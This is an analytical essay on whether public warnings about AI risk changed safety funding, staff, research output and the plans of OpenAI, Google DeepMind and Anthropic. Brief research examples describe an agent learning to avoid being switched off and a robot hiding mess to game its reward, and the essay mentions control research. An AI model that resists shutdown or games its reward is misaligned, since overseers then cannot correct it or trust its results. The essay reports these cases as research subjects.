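In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Global spending on AI safety that year was about $9 million by one estimate, slightly less than one year of the grant. The money was for general use, but Open Philanthropy mainly hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI says its nonprofit raised roughly $135 million in total, so a funder worried about AI apparently supplied about a fifth of it.

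Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety between 2017 and 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. If that figure includes its grant to OpenAI, about 9 percent of the money went directly to a frontier lab. Nobody seems to have estimated how much more reached the labs indirectly, when they hired people whom donors had helped train. Halcyon Futures, which funds new safety organizations, says it has supported 200 career changes but doesn't say where those people went to work.

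Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has begun trying to draw people out of the labs. In September 2026, its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* suggested that many employees of frontier labs could do more good by starting their own projects. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by former lab researcher Geoffrey Irving.

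According to the same post, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its total giving grew by just over half in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. AI safety funding more than doubled that year, so it made up a larger share of the total.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grantmaking platform, lists the other large funders. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many are guesses, and adding them counts some money twice because funders give to one another. They also include $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. By November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it had said in June it was finalizing.

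Estimates of safety funding differ even for a single funder. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million by adding up two public lists of grants, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. The AI list alone totals $324 million, less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reports. The $168 million for 2024 is half of Longterm Wiki's total for eight years. Spending may have grown that fast, but Longterm Wiki's older total was probably based on a narrower definition or missed some grants.

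The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Its total rose to $64 million in 2026 because Moskovitz joined as a second donor, while Tallinn contributed about as much as before. That increase came late for a response to the 2023 letters. The smaller Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in 2026.

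Coefficient Giving says it is acting urgently partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. The head of its AI grantmaking had also come to expect it sooner, largely because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, the labs' revenue growth and his daily use of AI. He also wanted safety organizations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. So forecasts had some influence, but AI's technical and commercial progress seems to have had more.

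Most of the largest funders of AI safety were active before the 2023 warnings, which suggests that the warnings did not persuade many wealthy people to start giving. Longview Philanthropy dates from 2018, and Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, from 2019. Exceptions include the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million in September 2026. Longview may also be passing on money from new donors whom it advises.

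Older warnings clearly affected funding. Tallinn's fund has organized about $216 million in gifts and grants, so the blog posts that persuaded him helped finance both the labs he invested in and some of the people trying to restrain AI labs.

### Safety staff and publications

By one estimate, the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number doing technical work rose from about 300 to 600, but it had already begun to grow faster around 2020, before the best-known letters. The number working on policy, governance and campaigning began to grow faster around 2023, which is consistent with the letters having an effect. But some of the largest new employers were government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, so any influence the letters had on these jobs probably came through governments.

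The count includes 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are an outsider's estimates, made largely from websites, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A member of one Berkeley center said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed. The count also leaves out many academics who work on safety at organizations without "safety" in their names.

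Research papers are easier to count. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety. The share of accepted papers with that label rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 8.3 percent in 2026, even though the conferences had grown much larger.

| Year | Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | Survival and Flourishing Fund grants | Safety papers as a share of those accepted |
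|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not given on the same basis | $33 million | 1.5% |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million | 4.2% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million | 6.1% |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected | $64 million | 8.3% (two of three conferences) |

The share of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Researchers had to submit papers for 2023 by May of that year, so that spring's warnings could have had little effect before 2024. But 2024 was also the first full year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave researchers powerful chatbots to study. A graduate student might write about tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules because she feared human extinction, or because chatbots had become the main subject in her field.

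Researchers outside the organized safety community wrote most of the new papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that the project could check in 2026. Google DeepMind employees worked on 107 of the safety papers since 2019, OpenAI employees on 74 and Anthropic employees on 51. Together these make up at most a tenth of the total, although labs also publish a lot of safety work on their own websites.

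Outside scorecards add little to what is known about how much money, staff and computing power the labs devote to safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave no company better than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people. The grades cover policies and practices, so a lab could improve its grade by publishing a better plan without hiring anyone to carry it out.

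### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, repeated the warning in the company's own name. It said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. OpenAI set a goal of solving the problem in four years and promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work over that period.

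OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, telling successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch. The promise of a large supply of chips would have appealed strongly to them, so it could have helped OpenAI recruit even if the company never kept it. OpenAI filled part of the team with researchers from its existing alignment team rather than new hires.

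The wording committed OpenAI to less than a fifth of its future computing power, because "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power that month and doubled its supply every year. If it had set aside 20 units in each of the four years, safety's share would have fallen from 20 percent in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. If it had instead set aside 20 units in total, five a year, the share would have fallen from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

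The team did not know which of these OpenAI meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said the company never set out how to calculate the figure. It might even have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

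The team received too little computing power for this ambiguity to explain the shortfall. Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent of the 2023 supply. OpenAI reviewed allocations every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised share each time. When researchers asked for extra chips between reviews, senior managers routinely refused. The *New Yorker* later estimated, according to Tech Brew, that the team received only about 1 or 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

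Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, Altman returned, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the promise depended on one executive's standing, but if the shortage was there from the start, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the computing power it had promised.

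The team produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. By August, at least eight more safety researchers had left the company (Fortune, 2024). Leike went to work on alignment at Anthropic, so the field lost fewer safety researchers than OpenAI did.

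Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or stock, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. But the sources agree about the size of the shortfall, and their accounts match what Leike said under his own name. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model", and they emphasized testing models in development more than theoretical work for later ones. OpenAI could therefore have been increasing some kinds of safety work while giving too few resources to the team responsible for the danger it had warned about.

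### Safety spending and everything else

Because Anthropic has moved to sell shares to the public, its accounts are the best available guide to what a frontier lab spends. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.5 billion in the third, or $28.1 billion over six months. Manifund's figures imply that all the large safety donors together give $1.85 billion in 2026. Half of that, about $930 million, is about 3.3 cents for every dollar Anthropic spent in those six months.

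The true figure is probably between 1.8 and 3.5 cents. The lower number includes only Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, in case the estimates for the other donors are badly inflated. The higher one includes all the donors but excludes $2 billion in accounting charges for Anthropic's program to match its employees' charitable gifts. Both are calculated as if donors gave evenly over the year, which is only roughly true, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone.

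This comparison uses Anthropic's whole budget, much of which pays for serving customers and some of which pays for the company's own safety research. If only a third of the budget went into making models more capable, the ratio would be about 10 cents to the dollar. Adding the other labs' spending would lower it again.

Total spending on safety has certainly risen, but donations have probably grown more slowly than the labs' spending. By Manifund's figures, safety donations will grow about 3.3-fold from 2025 to 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. Its spending may have grown more slowly than its revenue, but spending could have grown as little as 3.3-fold only if Anthropic had been spending almost four times its revenue a year earlier. Safety's share of conference papers rose over the same period, even though safety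 donations probably shrank relative to the labs' spending. A safety paper can cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

The labs' own spending on safety could easily exceed all the donations. Anthropic could match all the donors on Manifund's list combined by devoting 2.6 percent of its spending, at its third-quarter rate, to safety. It may already spend much more than that. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes training new models, experiments, internal use and safety research, which the accounts do not separate. In modeling a lab's computing power, Gan assumes that 5 percent goes to safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues have called for at least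 a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

A lab could devote a much larger share of its computing power to safety without slowing down. In Gan's scenario, half of the lab's computing power goes to making AI more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Raising safety's share to 14.8 percent by taking computing power from customers lowers the risk to about 58 percent without delaying any new capability. Raising it to 14.3 percent by cutting capability research to 40.7 percent instead lowers the risk to about 55 percent and delays progress by at most 1.2 months. These percentages depend on assumptions about a danger nobody has measured, but they show why a rise in safety spending after a warning would not be evidence of restraint.

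Anthropic's future commitments are much larger than its current spending. According to Nolan, it has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A week earlier, the headline of Forlini (2026) put its planned spending on computing alone at up to $567 billion. If Anthropic spent 1 percent of the $895.4 billion on safety, that would be about $9 billion, nearly five times what all the donors on Manifund's list were expected to give in 2026. But the commitments cover several years of contracts, and Anthropic has not yet spent the money.

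Amodei was publicly calling for the industry to slow down weeks before Anthropic disclosed these plans. The plans don't strictly contradict him, because Anthropic could move chips from capability research to safety without breaking a contract. Gan quotes the company's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". But Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, and bills of this size make it expensive to sell less or delay a better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down to investors both the danger of AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. The prospectus may understate what the company would give up because it is written to sell shares, and speeches about safety may exaggerate it.

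### What counts as safety

OpenAI's 2017 work on training AI with human judgments began as safety research. The same technique later helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay to use. OpenAI still listed the technique as a current alignment method in its Superalignment announcement, but warned that it would fail for systems much smarter than the people judging them. Money spent on the technique made products better and may have made them safer, but by OpenAI's account it would not solve the problem the warnings were about.

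In a hypothetical lab with 100 researchers, four study how to control superintelligence, six test models for dangerous abilities, and 15 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The lab could truthfully report that 4, 10 or 25 percent of its researchers work on safety. If it used the narrowest definition one year and the broadest the next, its safety staff would appear to have grown sixfold without anyone changing jobs. Altman left the definition similarly open when he told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

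Counts of safety papers have the same problem because they include work that can also help a developer build a better product, such as training models to behave as intended (457 of the 2,328 papers) and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (657). Only nine papers concern control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to.

Some companies' contributions to safety also promote what they sell. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Providing it could cost Nvidia much less than that. Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, set up a $5 million safety fund that partly pays for the time of experts on its own platform. Adding these sums to cash grants exaggerates what the companies gave up.

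Labs have an economic reason to favor safety work that also improves their products. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies underinvest in safety research because they have to pay for it up front, while rivals share the benefits and competition for customers rewards other kinds of research. These reasons are weaker for work that also makes a model more useful, since the lab can recover the cost from customers. In October 2023, several labs set up a joint fund for outside safety research with just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. By November 2026 the fund seemed to be closing.

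For the same reason, spending that brings a lab no commercial benefit is better evidence that a warning changed its behavior. OpenAI's Superalignment team came close to a test of this, because it worked on AI systems that did not yet exist and so could not be sold. OpenAI promised the team computing power at the height of public concern, then failed to provide it when other teams wanted the same chips.

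Research that serves both safety and products still has some value as safety work. A method that makes a company's chatbot more obedient to customers might one day prevent a disaster. But the company would have had a commercial reason to develop it even if nobody had warned about extinction.

Growth makes the effect of warnings even harder to detect. A lab that always spends 5 percent of its budget on safety will spend ten times as much when its budget grows tenfold. If someone publishes an open letter just before that growth, the lab can point to a tenfold increase since the letter, though its priorities have not changed. More capable models also require more safety work. An AI agent that can break into computer networks needs tests and safeguards that a simple chatbot did not, and a company may pay for them because it fears lawsuits or losing customers.

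## What companies did after the letters and forecasts of 2015 to 2025

Budgets grow for many reasons, so the dates of companies' decisions can be more informative than the amounts they spend. The dates can at least show whether a lab started something before the warning that might seem to have prompted it.

### The 2015 letter and the first safety papers

The open letter of January 2015 followed a conference in Puerto Rico that Musk and dozens of other signers attended, according to Stop Killer Robots. The letter recommended more research on making AI do what people want. It didn't ask any company to stop or delay anything, so people in the industry could easily sign it. Just over 70 scientists and safety researchers signed at first, by CSER's count, and the total later passed 11,000. The Future of Life Institute's list of signers includes DeepMind's founders; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's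 AI lab; Ilya Sutskever, then at Google; and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia.

The first prominent safety papers from the labs came about 17 months later. In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published work on AI agents that people can safely interrupt. An agent that learns from rewards may get less reward when someone switches it off, and so learn to avoid being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong worked out how to keep interruptions from teaching an agent to do this. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* reports that this is possible in theory even for an ideal agent that learns to behave optimally in any computable environment.

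The same month, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five problems that engineers could start on immediately. In one example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess covers up the mess instead of cleaning it. Olah (2016) announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that AI risks had received a lot of public attention but that most of the discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Public warnings may therefore have encouraged the paper by giving researchers a debate they wanted to improve.

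But some of the people who wrote the papers had also given the warnings. Orseau and Armstrong had both signed the 2015 letter, as had Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*. A third, Dario Amodei, had been discussing the dangers of AI since at least 2013. They might well have written the same papers without the letter. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, written for the institute behind the letter, described *Concrete Problems* as part of a trend and didn't claim any credit for it. DeepMind's founders had also obtained a promise of an ethics board when they sold their company to Google, a year before the letter.

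### The request for a six-month pause

In its letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, starting at once and in a way that outsiders could verify. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. OpenAI had written a month earlier that the most advanced projects might "at some point" need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute quoted this and said that point had come.

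No lab announced a pause. Some company heads signed the letter, including Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, according to Fortune (2023). Stability AI released a new language model four weeks later. The model was far smaller than GPT-4, so releasing it did not contradict Mostaque's signature, but the pause would have required very little of a company like his. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies might have had to stop some of their work, did not sign.

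When Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, discussed the letter on a podcast that week, the interviewer asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. Pichai replied that this would mean little if others carried on, and that he saw no effective way to pause without government involvement. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, reports that Pichai thought the organizers had meant the letter as a conversation starter.

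Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He had a point, since the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute's staff later suggested measuring power by the computation used in training, but did not propose a number. Rivals could not have worked out the threshold themselves, because Altman's own company, OpenAI, had refused to publish how much computation GPT-4 took, citing competition and safety.

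Altman also called an early version of the letter "sort of silly" for stating that OpenAI was training GPT-5. He said the company was not training it and would not for some time. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, he also said OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out. A pause on larger models would not have affected that work.

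Hassabis explained his refusal years later to Sebastian Mallaby, the historian of DeepMind. He said that only the signers would have stopped, and that nobody could have monitored the rest of the world, including China. He also thought a moratorium could make things worse, because chips and data centers would keep improving during it. After ten years, a gifted programmer might have the computing power of a data center at home, and many unknown competitors would replace the handful of labs whose leaders know each other.

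That last argument is much weaker against the six-month pause proposed in the letter. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a given training run becomes 97 percent cheaper over ten years but only 16 percent cheaper over six months. His objection about monitoring is harder to answer, because the pause was supposed to be verifiable and no one had a system for verifying it. Pichai and Hassabis both based their objections on what other developers would do. A lab head who would gladly stop if the others did would say this, but so would one who planned to race whatever the others did, so it is impossible to tell from their objections alone which kind they were.

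### What the labs trained in 2023

OpenAI came close to doing what the letter asked. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that the company had no plans to start training GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. Someone who looked only at the dates of OpenAI's largest training runs might conclude that the letter caused a pause of more than a year.

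Altman never presented this as a concession, though, and long gaps between major models were normal for OpenAI. It released GPT-4 33 months after it first offered GPT-3 to developers, and a six-month pause within a gap that long could go unnoticed. It also kept selling and improving GPT-4, and released a cheaper and faster version in November 2023.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and in May it announced that it was training Gemini, a family of models meant to compete with GPT-4. In December, it reported that the largest Gemini model beat GPT-4 on most of the standard tests Google used. By that measure, Google spent part of the six months training the kind of system that the letter had asked labs not to train. In March 2024, Anthropic released a model that it also ranked above GPT-4.

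Google's conduct is better evidence of the letter's effect than OpenAI's, because Google had a large training run that it could have stopped. But Google already had strong reasons to hurry before the letter, because ChatGPT had embarrassed the company and its leaders were trying to catch up.

### How the organizers judged their own letter

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in September 2023 that he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down, since many feared being called Luddites. By that standard, he was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter". Musk had said in June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause but wanted his view on record, according to Fortune (2023).

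In March, however, the Future of Life Institute had written that its "central hope" was for the companies in the AI race to pause and coordinate. When an appeal fails, its organizers have an obvious motive to remember a more modest aim. But the institute wrote the March document to persuade, so it may have overstated its hope.

Tegmark blamed the labs' behavior on a race. That September he said that many company heads privately wanted a pause, but that no company could pause alone. He compared them to drivers speeding through thick fog toward a cliff, drawn by money at the edge. He thought many of them believed that whoever got there first would gain enough power to stop the others. If he was right about their beliefs, they would also have taken a warning that catastrophe was near as a sign that this power was near.

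Other signers were less satisfied than Tegmark with the first six months. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He said no major company had committed to disclosing its training data or sharing enough about how it built its models.

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter*, on the institute's behalf, that the companies had not paused and, if anything, had sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure for training larger models. He acknowledged that year's new laws, orders and summits, but concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on the companies. Aguirre ran the institute, so he had no reason to exaggerate the failure of its most famous request, except that portraying the companies as reckless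 supported his case for regulation. His review doesn't suggest that the letter caused the acceleration. ChatGPT had already started the race, and investors could see its success for themselves.

### The sentence that lab heads did sign

Two months after the pause letter, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Fortune (2023) reported that many of its leading signatories had not signed the pause letter. The statement named no company and set no deadline, so a lab could sign it without changing its plans.

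Hassabis told Mallaby that he had thought "long and hard" before signing the statement and would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict those, including LeCun, who said there was no risk. Afterwards, he said, anyone who claimed that AI safety needed no debate would face a list of serious people who disagreed. He thus saw the statement as aimed at skeptics and governments, and did not describe it as a promise about DeepMind.

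In the following year OpenAI promised computing power for safety that it largely failed to deliver, three labs published safety frameworks, and all of them released stronger models. The same executives had refused a request to pause, which might have delayed them by months, and accepted one that required nothing of them. They may have been hypocritical, but someone who sincerely feared extinction and thought a pause by a few Western labs would be useless could have made the same choices.

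### Forecasts as reasons to hurry

Readers can accept a forecast's date and disregard the danger, so a timeline can affect a company differently from a warning. Tegmark described something like this in September 2023, when lab leaders and leading researchers who had once expected AGI to take decades were telling him that it might arrive in one or two years. Over the same months their companies sped up. Shorter timelines did not make them stop, but may not have made them speed up either, since the success of GPT-4 could have both shortened the timelines and attracted investment.

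Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by about 2027, urged the labs to guard their secrets from China, and predicted that the US government would take over AGI development. His own investment firm is the clearest case of someone acting on the forecast to make money. By the summer of 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and had bought shares in companies that would profit from an AI boom, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. Most of that money went to the shareholders who sold, not to the labs. The purchases could still have helped the boom indirectly, since a higher share price makes it easier for a supplier to raise money and expand.

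In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The recommendation closely resembled Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which had circulated widely in Washington, but a commission created to monitor China could have recommended competing with it without the essay. In July 2024, only seven weeks after *Situational Awareness* appeared, Altman argued that democracies had to keep their lead over authoritarian states in AI. That argument also suited his company, which wanted government support for new data centers.

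There is little evidence that Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" led any lab to spend more. Press reports in March 2024 had already described plans by Microsoft and OpenAI for a data center costing as much as $100 billion, and Aschenbrenner cited those reports as evidence for his forecast. OpenAI and its partners announced an even larger project, Stargate, in January 2025. That announcement does not show that the essay inspired the spending, because Aschenbrenner was partly describing plans that already existed.

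The essay's effect on caution is also hard to trace. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to take security far more seriously, and nine days after he published, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board. Companies seldom find and vet a director in nine days, so OpenAI had very likely chosen him before the essay came out.

*AI 2027* was intended as a warning and has two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time to build a safer system. In May 2025, US vice president JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it and worried about some of the same things. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Roussel and colleagues' model would predict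 this mix of worry about AI and hesitation to pause because of the rivalry, though Vance may have held his view of China long before he read the scenario.

*AI 2027* probably contained little that the labs did not already believe. A month before it appeared, Anthropic told the White House that it expected extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal similar to the scenario's central event. He need not have taken the idea from Kokotajlo, who had learned about OpenAI's ambitions by working there.

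Shorter timelines have also led people who want more caution to act faster. Coefficient Giving cited shorter timelines when it sped up its safety grants in 2026. So the best-documented responses to timelines are an investment fund and larger grants, both from outside the labs.

### A book and a call for prohibition

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban on developing superintelligence, backed by force if necessary. This went far beyond the 2023 pause letter, which Yudkowsky had declined to sign because he thought six months was too short. To meet the book's demands, a lab would have had to abandon its main business, and none did. Within ten weeks of the book's publication, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released new leading models.

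Those releases are a poor test of the book's effect. The companies had trained most or all of the models before it came out, and a reader at a lab who changed her mind in September could at best have influenced much later models. A before-and-after comparison works better for a decision a company can reverse in a day, such as whether to sign a statement.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and scientific agreement on safety. More than 134,000 people eventually signed, according to the institute, at least twice as many as had signed the pause letter. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but none of the people running the leading labs did. Six days after the call, Altman announced the goal of building an automated researcher. Two weeks after the call, Mustafa Suleyman, who had signed the 2015 letter as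 a founder of DeepMind, announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft and promised that it would build only systems that stay under human control.

Industry leaders signed letters calling for research in 2015 and for AI risk to be made a priority in 2023, but declined to sign letters in 2023 and 2025 calling for a stop to the development of more powerful AI. The difference could come from how much each request would have required them to give up, but also from changes in their own positions. Several of the 2015 signers were researchers at companies for which AI was a sideline, and by 2025 they ran businesses that depended on it.

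### Where the safety frameworks came from

The labs' clearest policy change after the 2023 letters was to publish safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky worked that year with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop the idea and persuade labs to adopt it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, six months after the pause letter.

Anthropic's policy consisted of conditional commitments. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. If it could not put that protection in place, it would pause development and release. A pause would therefore depend on a model's abilities rather than a date. Anthropic (2026) later said it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster and start a "race to the top" in which other companies copied it.

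The pause letter may have helped create demand for such a policy, since labs that refused to stop in March needed to say when they would stop. But the group that became METR had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, which came eight days before the date on the letter. Karnofsky has also written that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he is not neutral, but his account fits the policies, which mostly covered tests and safeguards.

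Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. The timing of the later frameworks matches the government summits much better than it matches the letters.

| Date | What the company did | What happened around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic published the first framework | The British summit at Bletchley Park was six weeks away |
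| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI published a trial version | OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated Altman a month earlier |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind published its framework | The Seoul summit opened four days later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs | The deadline set at Seoul was the Paris summit of February 10–11 |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI added a clause about rivals | Competition from other labs had grown |
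| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic narrowed its next security standard | The standard took effect eight days later |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | Its newest model was close to a threshold |

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic with a framework.

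Only Anthropic published its framework close to the spring and summer of 2023, when the frameworks should have clustered if the open letters had set the timing. A company that publishes in the week of a government's deadline is probably responding to the deadline, even if it would have published something eventually. The letters may still have had an indirect effect by encouraging governments to hold summits. Staff who worried about AI shaped the content of the frameworks by designing many of the tests, but their influence does less to explain why Meta, whose chief AI scientist mocked fears of extinction, published one when it did.

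The frameworks changed some of what the labs built. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on stricter protections in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model needed them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but the safeguards are real. They took staff time and annoyed some customers, but did not require Anthropic to stop training.

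### How the commitments loosened

Anthropic's first framework let it relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened this exception, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to reach one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. It also doubled the time allowed between rounds of testing to six months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed tests.

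OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These clauses resemble the threats that sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A lab that could never respond to a reckless rival might have to choose between falling behind and breaking its commitments. But the threat of a response only restrains rivals that care about it. A developer with no framework and no interest in safety would ignore the threat, and its next release could give every other lab permission to relax.

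Anthropic's changes also tended to come just before a rule would have applied. In May 2025, eight days before putting its next security standard into effect, it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. On February 10, 2026, it said it had concluded that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that a model might pursue its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to pause.

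Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to prove that a model was either safe or dangerous, so they made a weak case for action by other companies. The US government had become less interested in regulation, and one company might not be able to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor quotes one executive as telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

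Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had wanted it for about a year and that today's models did not prompt it. He also writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. To meet its old standards then, he says, the company would have had to pause, perhaps for years, or restrict its models so severely that the effect would be similar. By his account, Anthropic revised the promise because it might soon have had to act on it. He thinks keeping the promise would have been a mistake because other labs would have gone on without Anthropic.

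Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the old rule gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold. They also valued the new requirements to publish a list of safety goals and to report on risk every three to six months. Their main worries are that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

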